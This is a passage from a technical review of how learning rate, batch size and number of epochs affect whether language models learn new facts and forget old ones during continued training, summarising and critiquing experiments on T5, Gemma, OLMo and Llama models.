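Sharpness, the curvature of the loss, may explain this. In a one-dimensional valley with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature and x the distance from the bottom, a step of plain gradient descent at rate η moves the weight from x to (1 − ηh)x. If ηh is greater than 2, every step lands further from the bottom, so training can only settle where the curvature is below 2/η. Cutting the rate from 3e-4 to 3e-5 raises that limit tenfold, so the model can settle in a much narrower valley, but it can't stay there when the rate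 goes back up. This fits the suggestion from Gupta and colleagues that models climb out of a minimum during warmup and return towards it as the rate falls. Rofin and colleagues caution that there is no definitive proof that large language models, which use adaptive optimisers, follow the 2/η rule.

Ibrahim and colleagues extended the comparison in 2024. They pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then continued training on either SlimPajama or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Keeping the learning rate at the pretraining minimum of 3e-5 led to the least forgetting on both datasets, but also to the least learning on German. The models trained with a re-warmed and re-decayed rate clearly learned the new text best. Their results differed only slightly between peak rates of half, one and two times the original pretraining peak, with higher peaks again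 producing more learning and more forgetting.

These experiments measured loss on held-out text and did not test knowledge of dated facts. Their new corpora contained 200 to 300 billion tokens, compared with 168 million in the T5 update. A learning rate schedule that works well for hundreds of billions of tokens may change the model more than necessary when the new data is a year of news.

Researchers have tried several alternatives to a full second warmup. Li and colleagues lowered the peak learning rate with each update in their ten-year web benchmark, with good results when they also replayed old text. Gupta and colleagues warn that the rate would eventually become too small if a developer kept lowering it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose "infinite" schedules, which hold the rate constant from one corpus to the next. To release a model, a developer makes a copy and decays the rate while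 training the copy.

A related option is to resume from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decay. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek did this when it continued training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens, 30% of them replayed, to improve its coding. Most outside developers can't do this because they have only the finished weights.

Gupta and colleagues continued training from checkpoints at three stages of pretraining, and the latest checkpoint gave the best results on both old and new text. Kim, Lee and colleagues recommended a mid-stage checkpoint, as described above, but they tested invented facts in a much smaller update.

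### The pretraining rate and the fine-tuning rate

Three studies from spring 2026 connect forgetting to the rate used in pretraining as well as the rate used in the update.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained very small models, with 6 million parameters, on English text at several learning rates, stopping each at the same loss. They then trained each model on Spanish at several rates, again until all had reached the same loss. The models that forgot the least English combined a high pretraining rate with a low fine-tuning rate.

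Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate helped less and less. Once the rate is very low, lowering it further leaves the weights on nearly the same path during training and only increases the number of steps. For example, if training reaches the target in 1,000 steps at 1e-5, it needs about 10,000 steps at 1e-6 and preserves no more English.

When Marek and colleagues used replay, mixing English and Spanish sequences in each batch, the models could train at a high learning rate and reach the Spanish target quickly without the forgetting that high rates otherwise cause. This is probably because the English text contributes to the gradient, so when a step damages English, later steps soon correct it. Replay also performed well at a larger scale in the web-crawl benchmark, and the mechanism should apply to facts as well. But the Marek experiments taught tiny models a second language, so they don't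 show whether a developer can safely use a high rate to replace outdated facts, where old and new text disagree.

Watts and colleagues found the same effect of the pretraining rate in larger models. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on computer code at learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-2. For the same amount learned about code, models pretrained with a higher peak rate forgot less. A shorter decay at the end of pretraining also reduced forgetting, with the least forgetting when the rate decayed over the last 5% of training. Decaying over the last 20% gave the best model before fine-tuning.

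They also found lower curvature along the path of the fine-tuning update in models pretrained at higher learning rates, which supports the proposed mechanism. Rofin and colleagues similarly conclude that decaying the learning rate during pretraining makes a model sharper and therefore more prone to forgetting.

The evidence at realistic model sizes is more indirect. Watts and colleagues continued pretraining the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 for 50 billion tokens with Sharpness-Aware Minimization, an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss, but did not vary the pretraining rate. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the model lost 31% less of its general ability than one continued with the standard optimiser, but it had no advantage after fine-tuning on music texts. Flatness therefore helps in some cases. It is plausible that a high pretraining rate helps for the same reason, but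 none of these studies tested this on a large model or on facts. The finding is also of little use to someone updating a downloaded model, because its developers have already fixed the pretraining schedule.

### Gemma at eleven learning rates

Öncel and colleagues ran the most detailed learning-rate sweep on recent news, using Gemma 3 1B and their 6-billion-token corpus. The paper describes nine peak learning rates between 1e-6 and 3e-4, although its results tables list eleven. The table here shows a selection. The question scores are macro-F1, and the last column is average accuracy on 13 tests of general ability.

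| Peak learning rate | Multiple choice, before cutoff | Multiple choice, after cutoff | True or false, before cutoff | True or false, after cutoff | Average of the four | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1e-6 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 1e-5 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 3e-5 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
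| 1e-4 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3e-4 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

At a learning rate of 1e-6, the model barely changed. Its average score on news questions was highest at 3e-5, and at 3e-4 it was lower than the starting score. Öncel and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants current facts should use a learning rate of about 3e-5.

The best learning rate depends on the question format. On multiple-choice questions about events after the cutoff, the model did best at 1e-4, scoring 0.51 against 0.44 at 3e-5. With the two formats weighted equally, the two rates tie on new events. On older events, the higher rate was worse in both formats. The multiple-choice scores look like the trade-off in the T5 sweep, where new facts improve up to a fairly high rate while old ones slowly decline. The true-or-false scores for events before and after the cutoff rise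 and fall together, as they would if the model mainly became better at balancing "yes" and "no", which its accuracy scores already suggested.

General ability kept improving up to the highest rate, and Öncel and colleagues infer that the best rates for facts and for general ability are about a factor of ten apart. That inference is weaker than it looks. Three of the 13 tests account for the whole gain at 3e-4:

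- SciQ, a set of science questions, rose from 0.43 to 0.86. Llama and OLMo2 models of similar size scored above 0.9 before any update, so Gemma started from an oddly low score.
- ARC-Easy, another science test, rose from 0.46 to 0.64.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed at 0.38 at every lower rate and then jumped to 0.62. The two numbers add up to 1, as they would if the model had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

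Over the same range, the arithmetic score fell from 0.55 to 0.47. The higher rate may have helped Gemma handle the format of a few tests more than it improved general ability. By contrast, the average score of OLMo2 1B, the closest comparison, fell on the general tests from 0.65 at 1e-6 to 0.63 at 2.63e-5.

The other models had shorter sweeps. Scores here are again averages over the four kinds of news question.

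| Model | Rates tested | Before the update | Best result | At the highest rate tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1e-6 to 3e-4 | 0.46 | 0.51 at 3e-5 | 0.45 |
| OLMo2 1B | 1e-6 and 2.63e-5 | 0.45 | 0.50 at 1e-6 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1e-6 to 1e-5 | 0.47 | 0.46 at 1e-6 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1e-6 to 1e-5 | 0.51 | 0.54 at 3e-6 and 5e-6 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1e-6 and 1e-5 | 0.60 | 0.61 at both | 0.61 |

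Öncel and colleagues also counted the answers gained and lost at each learning rate. Both counts grew with the rate, but at the highest rates, losses overtook gains in Gemma and the smallest Llama and nearly caught up with them in the two larger Llamas.

Öncel and colleagues report that gains exceed losses by the most at rates from 1e-5 to 5e-5. But only Gemma was trained at rates above 2.63e-5, and OLMo2 1B was already worse than the original model at that rate. The Llama sweeps stopped at 1e-5, where the smallest model had lost 0.05. The recommended rate of 3e-5 is therefore a result for a single model, and they caution that the sweep needs repeating on other families. Their advice to tune the rate on held-out questions of the kind that matter is sounder than their recommendation of 3e-5.

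### Losses that reverse and runs that lose both

A model can also lose old facts temporarily. The sweeps on T5 and Gemma can't show this because they compare the models only before and after training. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) tracks accuracy on old facts during fine-tuning on new ones and finds that it collapses, then partly recovers. The recovery starts when the model has learned the new facts to a certain level. Varying the learning rate and batch size changed the number of steps to the low point by a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts at that point was nearly the same each time.

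A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper, but part of the extra loss was temporary. Stopping a run early may therefore exaggerate the harm done by a high rate. It would also exaggerate the harm done by a low rate if the run ended before the model had learned enough to recover. When rates are compared after an equal number of steps, one run may be at its low point and another well past it.

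Some runs show no trade-off between learning new facts and keeping old ones. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) compares five learning rates on new tasks with a fixed budget of 64 weight updates. Lower rates could improve both learning of the new task and retention of earlier correct answers. In a wider sweep of 36 runs, several at 1e-5 lost accuracy on both the new task and the old ones. The failed GPT-2 experiment at 1e-3, in which the model forgot old facts and got worse on new ones, follows the same pattern. Poor accuracy on old facts doesn't by itself show that learning new facts caused the loss, since the learning rate may have been too high.

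### Why a rate from one experiment doesn't transfer to another

The effect of a learning rate depends on the optimiser. Suppose the rate is 1e-4 and a weight's gradient is steady at 0.01. Plain gradient descent moves the weight by 1e-4 × 0.01, or 1e-6. AdamW divides the gradient by its usual size, so it moves the weight by roughly 1e-4, a hundred times as far. Adafactor, the optimiser used for T5, can also multiply the rate by the typical size of the weights in each matrix. If that size is 0.05, a rate of 1e-3 moves a weight by about 5e-5. The T5 rate of 1e-3 therefore doesn't necessarily move weights 33 times as far as Gemma's 3e-5.

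The effect of the learning rate also depends on the model. GPT-2 Large and T5 have similar numbers of parameters, but Jang and colleagues had to lower the rate for GPT-2 from 1e-3 to 1e-4 before it learned anything from plain training. At 1e-5, Gemma 3 1B improved on news questions while Llama 3.2 1B got worse, although the two have nearly the same number of parameters and trained on similar web text. The Llama model had gone through far more pretraining for its size, and the sharpness studies suggest that the shape of the loss around a model's weights also matters.

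LoRA changes the meaning of the rate again. In ordinary training, the optimiser moves the weights of a matrix W directly. In LoRA it moves two small matrices, A and B, and the model uses

W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

where r is the rank, the shared inner dimension of A and B, and α is a fixed multiplier. The change in the effective weights depends on α, r and the current sizes of both small matrices as well as on the learning rate. In the standard method B starts at zero, so at first A has no effect at all.

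Öncel and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA on Gemma was 3e-4, ten times the best rate for full training. At that rate, with r and α both set to 128, LoRA scored 0.52 on the news questions. Full training at 3e-4 scored 0.45, worse than the model without any update. Comparing the two methods only at 3e-4 would therefore favor LoRA by 0.07, but full training at its own best rate scored 0.51, almost as high as LoRA.

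## How does the batch size affect new and old facts?

A model trained with a small batch learns more from each exposure to a fact, but it also loses that gain after less additional training text. Chang and colleagues found both effects when they inserted invented passages into OLMo's pretraining. In short runs that repeat a few facts many times, small batches usually work better because the larger immediate gain matters more. There is much less evidence on how batch size affects old facts.

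### One passage's share of a step

When the batch is 16 times larger, each passage contributes a sixteenth as much to the average gradient, so with plain gradient descent it changes the weights a sixteenth as much. AdamW reduces this effect because it divides the average gradient by its usual size, which also falls as the batch grows. Random differences between sequences partly cancel in the average, so where they dominate, the usual size is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

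Suppose the passage's gradient is 1 and the other sequences' gradients are random numbers of typical size 1. In a batch of 128, the passage adds 1/128, or 0.0078, to an average whose usual size is 1/√128, or 0.088. AdamW divides the first number by the second, so the passage's push is about 9% of the learning rate. In a batch of 2,048, the push is about 2% of the learning rate, which is about four times weaker even though the batch is 16 times larger.

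Batch size also changes the number of training steps. When the number of epochs is fixed, as in most fine-tuning sweeps, a larger batch means fewer steps, so the weights move less overall. Chang and colleagues fixed the number of steps instead, so their larger batch trained on more text. The two kinds of experiment therefore measure different effects of batch size.

### Inserting invented passages into pretraining

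Chang and colleagues took OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, at checkpoints that had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the optimiser's state and resumed pretraining on OLMo's original training text, in the same order. Every 100 steps, they put invented passages from the Fictional Knowledge dataset at the front of some sequences and cut the same number of tokens from the end.

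Of the 120 passages, 40 appeared ten times as exact copies, 40 appeared ten times in different wordings, and 40 appeared once. The insertions stopped after 1,000 steps, and training continued on ordinary text for another 1,500. The researchers measured the log-probability of each probe's answer at every step.

The gain from an exposure does not arrive all at once. AdamW applies a running average of recent gradients, so only a tenth of a new gradient acts in the first step, and about 93% has acted after 25 steps. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found the same delay in another pretraining experiment, where the loss on a batch reached its lowest point about 25 steps after the model had trained on it. Chang and colleagues therefore look for the highest log-probability within 50 steps of each exposure and call it the local acquisition maximum. They define two measures from it:

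effectivity = (log-probability at the peak after an exposure) − (log-probability just before that exposure)

retainability(t) = [(log-probability t steps after the last peak) − (log-probability before the first exposure)] ÷ [(log-probability at the last peak) − (log-probability before the first exposure)]

Effectivity is the immediate gain, and retainability is the share of the total gain that remains after t more steps. If a probe is at −10 before the first exposure, −6 at the last peak and −8 after 500 more steps, its retainability at 500 steps is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

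### How fast the gain fades

Retainability fell roughly along a straight line when the researchers plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps:

retainability(t₂) − retainability(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

A larger decay constant a means faster forgetting. The paper calls this a power law, although a straight line against log(t) describes a logarithmic law.

The paper writes "log" without giving the base, which must be 10. For exact copies in the middle 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, it reports that the whole gain is gone at log(tokens) = 11.02. With natural logarithms, that would be about 61,000 tokens, which is impossibly early because it is less than 2% of a single training batch. In base 10, it is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps. The slope must also be in base 10, because with natural logarithms the fitted line would still be above 100% retention several hundred steps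 after the peak.

The decay constant for these memorization probes is 0.25, so the model loses a quarter of its original gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold. The line gives

retainability(t) = 0.25 × (4.40 − log₁₀ t)

which is 0.60 after 100 steps and 0.35 after 1,000. Forgetting is fast at first and then slows down.

### Batch 2,048 against batch 128

Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model with a batch of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, keeping each checkpoint's learning rate. The smaller batch gave higher effectivity, except for passages inserted only once. They attribute that exception to unstable early steps caused by resetting the optimiser's state in these runs.

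The table shows the results for exact copies in the middle checkpoint. The decay constants come directly from the paper. The paper gives the points of total loss as logarithms, which are converted here to tokens, and to steps at 2,048 tokens per sequence.

| Probe | Decay constant, batch 2,048 | Decay constant, batch 128 | Gain fully lost, batch 2,048 | Gain fully lost, batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
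| Memorization | 0.25 | 0.31 | 105 billion tokens (25,000 steps) | 2.8 billion tokens (10,800 steps) |
| Semantic | 0.25 | 0.29 | 95 billion tokens (22,800 steps) | 3.1 billion tokens (11,800 steps) |
| Compositional | 0.20 | 0.26 | 209 billion tokens (49,800 steps) | 3.0 billion tokens (11,300 steps) |

Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest gap between exposures to a fact that still lets gains accumulate. If the fact returns before its last gain has vanished, the next gain adds to what is left, and repeated exposures can eventually make the model state the fact. If it returns later, the model starts from zero each time. Based on the memorization figures, a fact would have to recur at least once every 105 billion tokens with the large batch, but at least once every 2.8 billion with the small one. The researchers conclude that small batches reduce the set of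 facts a model can learn from its pretraining text.

The gain disappeared 37 times sooner with the small batch when measured in tokens, but only 2.3 times sooner when measured in steps. The remaining factor of 16 arises because each small-batch step covers a sixteenth as much text. The pattern is similar across the other checkpoints and passage types. The small batch lost the entire gain sooner in tokens in all 18 comparisons, and sooner in steps in 16 of them.

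The comparison between the two runs therefore depends on whether training is measured in steps or in amount of text. After 1,000 steps, the fitted lines show 35% of the gain remaining with the large batch and 32% with the small one. Since the small-batch run started from a larger immediate gain, it may well have kept more in absolute terms. But 1,000 large-batch steps cover as much text as 16,000 small-batch steps, and the small-batch line has reached zero by step 16,000.

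The estimates of when the gain is completely lost are also extrapolations. The runs ended about 1,500 steps after the last insertion, so the estimate of 25,000 steps is about 17 times longer than the period measured, and it's unclear from the runs whether the gain would reach zero or level off. Chang and colleagues warn that the real threshold probably varies with how many related facts the text contains.

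Two features of the design could have exaggerated the effect of batch size. One is resetting the optimiser, but another of the paper's experiments suggests that this mattered little. In that experiment, the researchers kept the optimiser's state and trained with a batch size of 128 at a slightly lower constant learning rate. The decay constant for the same probes was 0.30, compared with 0.31 after a reset.

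The other is the proportion of invented text in each batch. If all 80 repeated passages shared a batch, as the paper's description suggests, they made up about 4% of the sequences in the large batch and 63% in the small one. Part of the larger immediate gain at batch 128 may then come from learning the passages' shared style. Chang and colleagues tested only two batch sizes and did not retune the learning rate for either.

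When a model is updated with recent news, whether the threshold matters depends on the size of the corpus. The news corpus in the 2021 benchmark has about 168 million tokens, so a fact mentioned once per epoch would recur well within either threshold. In a single pass through a 6-billion-token corpus, the size Öncel and colleagues used, a fact that appears only near the start could be forgotten by the end with the small batch but not with the large one. These thresholds come from one OLMo model at one learning rate, so they are only a rough guide.

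### Forgetting follows steps more than tokens

Results from a different task support counting in steps. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trains models to produce the identifier of the web page that answers a query. It retrained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with half to four times the usual batch size and a 4-billion-parameter model with twice the usual size, then compared the runs at the same sum of learning rates over steps. Over the interval measured, the smaller model kept 67–72% of its gain at every batch size, and the larger one kept 65–66%.

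The paper attributes this to Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, because the same summed learning rate moves the weights about as far at any batch size. A larger batch therefore allows more exposures for the same amount of forgetting. Doubling the batch size and raising the learning rate in proportion increased the 4-billion-parameter model's share of correct first answers from 37.9% to 43.5%.

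Larger batches also increased retention in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), which pretrained 1-billion-parameter models and tested how exactly they reproduced repeated text. Models trained with larger batches reproduced more of it, most clearly for sequences they had seen more than 32 times. The paper treats this as a drawback because it studies models reciting their training data. A developer adding facts might want a model to remember them without reciting the training text, and the test doesn't separate the two.

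Changing the batch size can also make scores hard to compare. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continued pretraining the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on text with inserted statements about an invented set of categories. It compared batch sizes of 32 and 1,024, with the same number of inserted sequences per batch. In both cases the model recalled the inserted statements best, extended them less well to other members of the same category, and did worst across categories. The magnitude of each effect was less stable, and the paper compares scores only within one batch size.

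### Critical batch size and the learning rate

In many training runs, experimenters change the learning rate along with the batch size. The linear scaling rule, which a 2017 study of image recognition made popular, multiplies both by the same factor. Under plain gradient descent, two steps with batch B and learning rate η move the weights by about

η × (g₁ + g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the average gradients of the two batches. One step on both batches together moves them by

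η′ × (g₁ + g₂) ÷ 2

The two movements match if η′ is twice η, assuming the first step changes the weights so little that g₂ stays about the same. The rule also restores a single passage's push, since η ÷ B doesn't change. Under Adam, the push shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, as in the example above, so the usual rule multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size grows.

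No adjustment of the learning rate works for ever. Averaging more sequences makes the gradient more accurate, but once it is accurate enough, further sequences add little. The critical batch size is the largest batch that still gives about the same loss for the same number of tokens, given a suitable learning rate. A common estimate of it is the gradient noise scale:

critical batch size ≈ (variance of the gradient between sequences) ÷ (squared length of the true gradient)

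If the sequences disagree strongly, the variance is large and a big batch is worthwhile.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, distrusted this estimate and measured the critical batch size directly. They took OLMo checkpoints and trained each one for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, scaling the learning rate by the square-root rule. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes. Over pretraining, it rose quickly from near zero and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens, for both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. The noise-scale estimate was several orders of magnitude too low.

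Chang and colleagues' large batch of about 4 million tokens is below that plateau, but the critical batch size describes average loss, not the learning of rare facts. When a fact occurs in only one sequence, the other sequences supply no extra information about it, so a larger batch dilutes the fact's gradient without making it more accurate, even if the batch is efficient for reducing average loss.

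### Joint sweeps of batch size and learning rate

The best learning rate seems to depend less on batch size than either scaling rule implies. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens of web text with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, tuning four optimisers at each size. All four reached their lowest loss with the smallest batches. As the batch size grew from 1 to 1,024, Adam's best learning rate rose only about threefold, whereas the square-root rule predicts a 32-fold rise.

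The small batches did well only after a change to Adam. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and a setting called β₂ determines how many steps it covers. With β₂ at 0.95, a gradient's weight in the average halves about every 13.5 steps. At batch size 16 that is 216 sequences, but at batch size 1 it is only 13 or 14, so the average becomes noisy. Marek and colleagues keep the same span of text by setting

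new β₂ = old β₂^(new batch size ÷ old batch size)

which turns 0.95 at batch size 16 into 0.997 at batch size 1. They argue that earlier reports of poor small-batch training came from leaving β₂ unchanged. Chang and colleagues do not describe such an adjustment, so part of the fast forgetting at batch 128 may be due to a poorly matched optimiser.

Training was also less sensitive to badly chosen learning rates when batches were small. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that makes full use of the hardware, and advise most people against accumulating gradients to simulate a larger one. They measured loss and, after fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, scores on mathematics problems, but did not test whether the models learned or forgot particular facts.

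O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) ran a much larger joint sweep in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a separate paper from the work on invented facts by O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues. They planned 1,008 dense-model runs on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four datasets from business customers. Each run trained on 5,000 examples for one epoch. The LoRA runs used batch sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the full fine-tuning runs used 16 and 64.

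Smaller batches reached lower loss, as expected from the design, since a batch of 8 takes 625 steps and a batch of 64 takes 78. The time per epoch was within about 10% across batch sizes. The best learning rate rose by about 17% with each doubling of the batch for the smaller Qwen3 models, but did not rise for the Llama models. Across the LoRA runs, most of the variation in final loss came from the dataset, and batch size and learning rate together explained very little of it.

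The table compares these results for a batch 16 times larger, assuming that each trend is steady over that range.

| Rule or finding | Factor by which the learning rate rises |
|---|---|
| Linear scaling, for plain gradient descent | 16 |
| Square-root scaling, for Adam | 4 |
| Marek and colleagues, Adam | about 1.6 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, smaller Qwen3 models | about 1.9 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, Llama models | 1 |

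On these figures, the learning rate that Chang and colleagues left unchanged in their small-batch runs could have been anywhere from about right to four times too high. If it was too high, it might also have sped up the forgetting.

The customer-data sweep scored models by validation loss, the customers' own task evaluations and, in some experiments, IFEval, a test of instruction-following. None of these measures whether a model has learned a particular new fact or kept an old one, so the finding that batch size and learning rate barely affect the loss may not carry over to CKL. In the learning-rate sweeps on T5 and Gemma, changing the rate had large effects on which facts the models could recall.

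### Small batches for injecting facts

Davidson and colleagues tuned batch size and learning rate for factual recall when they taught their eight models invented facts, searching batch sizes from 4 to 64 and learning rates from 5e-7 to 1e-5 for each model. They first looked for the model's critical batch size, then lowered both settings while checking that the model still gave valid answers and did not, for example, offer an invented drug as a cure for malaria.

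Smaller batches with more steps worked better than larger ones. The best settings depended on the model and did not transfer reliably, even within one family or between models of the same size.

| Model | Batch size | Learning rate for new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32 | 5e-6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32 | 3e-6 |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 8 | 3e-6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16 | 7e-6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16 | 3e-6 |
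| Llama 3.2 11B | 32 | 2e-6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 16 | 5e-6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16 | 7e-6 |

When the researchers later changed the answers to the facts, they kept each batch size and halved the learning rate. For training on unrelated facts, they divided the original rate by two or five. They chose these reductions because with them the models still gave valid answers and did not lose accuracy on the control questions.

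The paper's explanations for the batch sizes are weaker than the finding. One is that learning facts tolerates little "batch noise", but small batches are noisier, so this would favour larger ones. Another is that the Phi-4 models can't cope with large batches or high learning rates because their carefully built training data puts them in sharper minima. That fits Phi-4 Mini's batch size of 8, but Phi-4 14B used a higher learning rate than Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.2 11B. A simpler explanation is that smaller batches give more training steps per epoch. With 150 facts in ten wordings each, an epoch of 1,500 sentences takes 188 steps at a batch size of 8 and 47 at 32.

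Davidson and colleagues' result differs from Chang and colleagues' mostly because of how long the model must retain a fact. Every sentence in Davidson and colleagues' data states one of the invented facts, and each fact recurs on average every 150 sentences. That is about 19 steps at a batch size of 8 and 5 steps at 32, so little of the gain can fade before the next exposure. Davidson and colleagues also test the models while these exposures are still going on. Under those conditions, a small batch helps because each exposure has a larger effect and the model takes more steps, while the faster fading hardly matters.

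In the pretraining experiment, by contrast, a passage recurs only every 100 steps, with ordinary text in between, and later stops appearing. Both runs have the same number of steps, so the small batch gets no extra steps to make up for its faster fading. A passage also makes up only 1/2,048 of the large pretraining batch, whereas a sentence makes up 1/8 to 1/32 of a batch in Davidson and colleagues' chosen settings.

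A realistic news update resembles pretraining in that most of its sequences don't contain a given fact, but it resembles fact injection in that the developer can repeat the corpus. A small batch makes sense if the important facts recur often and the run is short. For a long single pass in which many facts appear once, the OLMo results favour a larger batch, or at least a lower learning rate near the end.

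### Old facts

None of these experiments isolates the effect of batch size on facts the model knew before the update. Chang and colleagues measured how long models keep newly inserted facts, and Davidson and colleagues' control questions mainly test whether models also give the new answers to questions on related topics. Kim, Lee and colleagues varied the batch size in a CKL experiment, but one of their large-batch runs collapsed, probably because of its short warmup.

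*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* suggests that the number of new facts may matter more than the batch size. In its experiments, batch size changed when accuracy on old facts temporarily collapsed, but reducing the number of new facts made the collapse shallower. When trained on facts about 125 or 250 new people instead of 500, one model kept its accuracy on old facts above 90% throughout.

The best evidence that a smaller batch can go with less forgetting concerns skills. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned models for two epochs, then tested them on the new task and on nine kinds of earlier ability, including coding, mathematics and general knowledge. They compared two settings for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to choose the right software tool. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batch scored 1.03 points less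 on the new task than the run with the higher learning rate and larger batch, a difference of about one of the 97 test questions, but 9.27 points more on the earlier abilities.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that small batches work well with low learning rates because, with the number of epochs fixed, they give the model enough small steps to learn the task. But their comparison changes both settings at once. Training with a smaller batch at the same learning rate would take more steps and could move the weights further, so the lower rate may account for most or all of the improvement.

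## Do more epochs make new facts stick?

Repeating the new text helps a model learn facts during the first few epochs. After that, further passes change almost nothing in some experiments, while in others the model loses old facts, general skills and part of what it had just learned. This harm is most likely when the corpus is small and the wording is the same every time.

The evidence that repetition helps comes from the insertion experiment by Chang and colleagues, in which gains added up if the model saw a passage again before the previous gain had faded completely.

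A toy calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose each exposure raises the log-probability of an answer by g, and a share r of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. Just after the nth exposure the total gain is

g × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = g × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

With g = 1 and r = 0.5, the total is 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and it never exceeds 2. However many epochs follow, the answer becomes at most about seven times as likely as it was, so an answer that started at one in a thousand would still be unlikely. Real gains probably level off sooner, because Chang and colleagues found that the first encounter with a passage has the largest effect. A passage returns only after a full pass through the corpus, so r is higher when the corpus is small.

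The argument against more epochs is that each pass also changes weights that store other facts, even after the model has learned most of what is in the text. AdamW rescales the gradients, so its steps stay about the same size even if all the gradients shrink as the model memorises the text.

### Eight epochs on a tenth of the news

Jang and colleagues compared three of their T5 runs, all with the same peak learning rate, and attributed forgetting to repeated data. The table gives the old-fact score for each run. The score before any update was 24.17.

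| New text | Epochs | Steps | Plain training | K-Adapter, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the news (168 million tokens) | 4 | 25,000 | 12.89 | 19.59 |
| A random tenth of it | 8 | 5,000 | 11.86 | 18.16 |
| The earlier half of that tenth | 8 | 2,500 | 9.68 | 19.11 |

Under plain training, the model forgot more after eight epochs on a tenth of the news than after four epochs on all of it, even though the eight-epoch run took a fifth as many steps. The model forgot most in the shortest run, so the length of training can't be the only cause of forgetting.

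However, the runs differ in more than the number of epochs. The smaller corpora contain fewer different articles. Warmup takes 10% of each run, so the model reached the peak learning rate after 500 steps on the one-tenth corpus and after 2,500 on the full corpus. The two small runs both lasted eight epochs, so the gap between 11.86 and 9.68 must come from the narrower text, the shorter schedule or chance, not the epoch count.

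Chance matters more for the first comparison. The rerun in the learning-rate sweep scored 11.19, a change of 0.7 points due to chance alone. The gap to the full corpus is therefore 1.0 or 1.7 points, depending on which run is used. Jang and colleagues report the same trend for K-Adapter, but its smallest run forgot less than the middle one. A cleaner test would use the same tenth of the corpus and change only the number of epochs.

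The model also learned more about the earlier half of the news when it trained on that half alone. With plain training, it scored 20.60 on questions about that half after eight epochs, compared with 17.77 after eight epochs on the whole tenth.

A model can learn a new fact in one epoch and lose it in the next. Jang and colleagues list the plainly trained model's answers after each of four epochs on the full corpus. When asked to complete a sentence about the bail set for Kyle Rittenhouse, an American defendant in the news at the time, the model gave the correct figure of $2 million only after the third epoch. After the fourth, it answered $1 million. They chose their examples to show where plain training fails, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

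### Ten epochs on revised Wikipedia pages

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tested models after every epoch. They chose 50 people and 50 places from the Wikipedia part of Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus. For each, they took its main page and the 99 other pages that mention it most. After removing duplicates, they had 9,171 pages, which they replaced with the January 2025 versions. The style is therefore familiar to the model, and only the content has changed.

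GPT-4o wrote questions from the main pages, and the researchers selected ten for each person or place. The questions cover the person or place's current state, events at a given time, links to other people and places, and plain facts. Some repeat a question in different words. The score is the share of the words in the correct answer that appear in the model's reply, so "Macron" earns half credit when the answer is "Emmanuel Macron". Two multiple-choice tests track general skills. One has 1,400 questions from MMLU, a test of many school and university subjects, and the other has 100 questions on social reasoning.

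The instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained for ten epochs with LoRA and a batch size of two. The table shows the results for ordinary LoRA training, in percent.

| Epoch | OLMo 7B: recall | OLMo 7B: general tests | Llama 1B: recall | Llama 1B: general tests | Llama 8B: recall | Llama 8B: general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 64 | 30 | 50 | 52 | 72 |
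| 2 | 45 | 54 | 35 | 36 | 52 | 54 |
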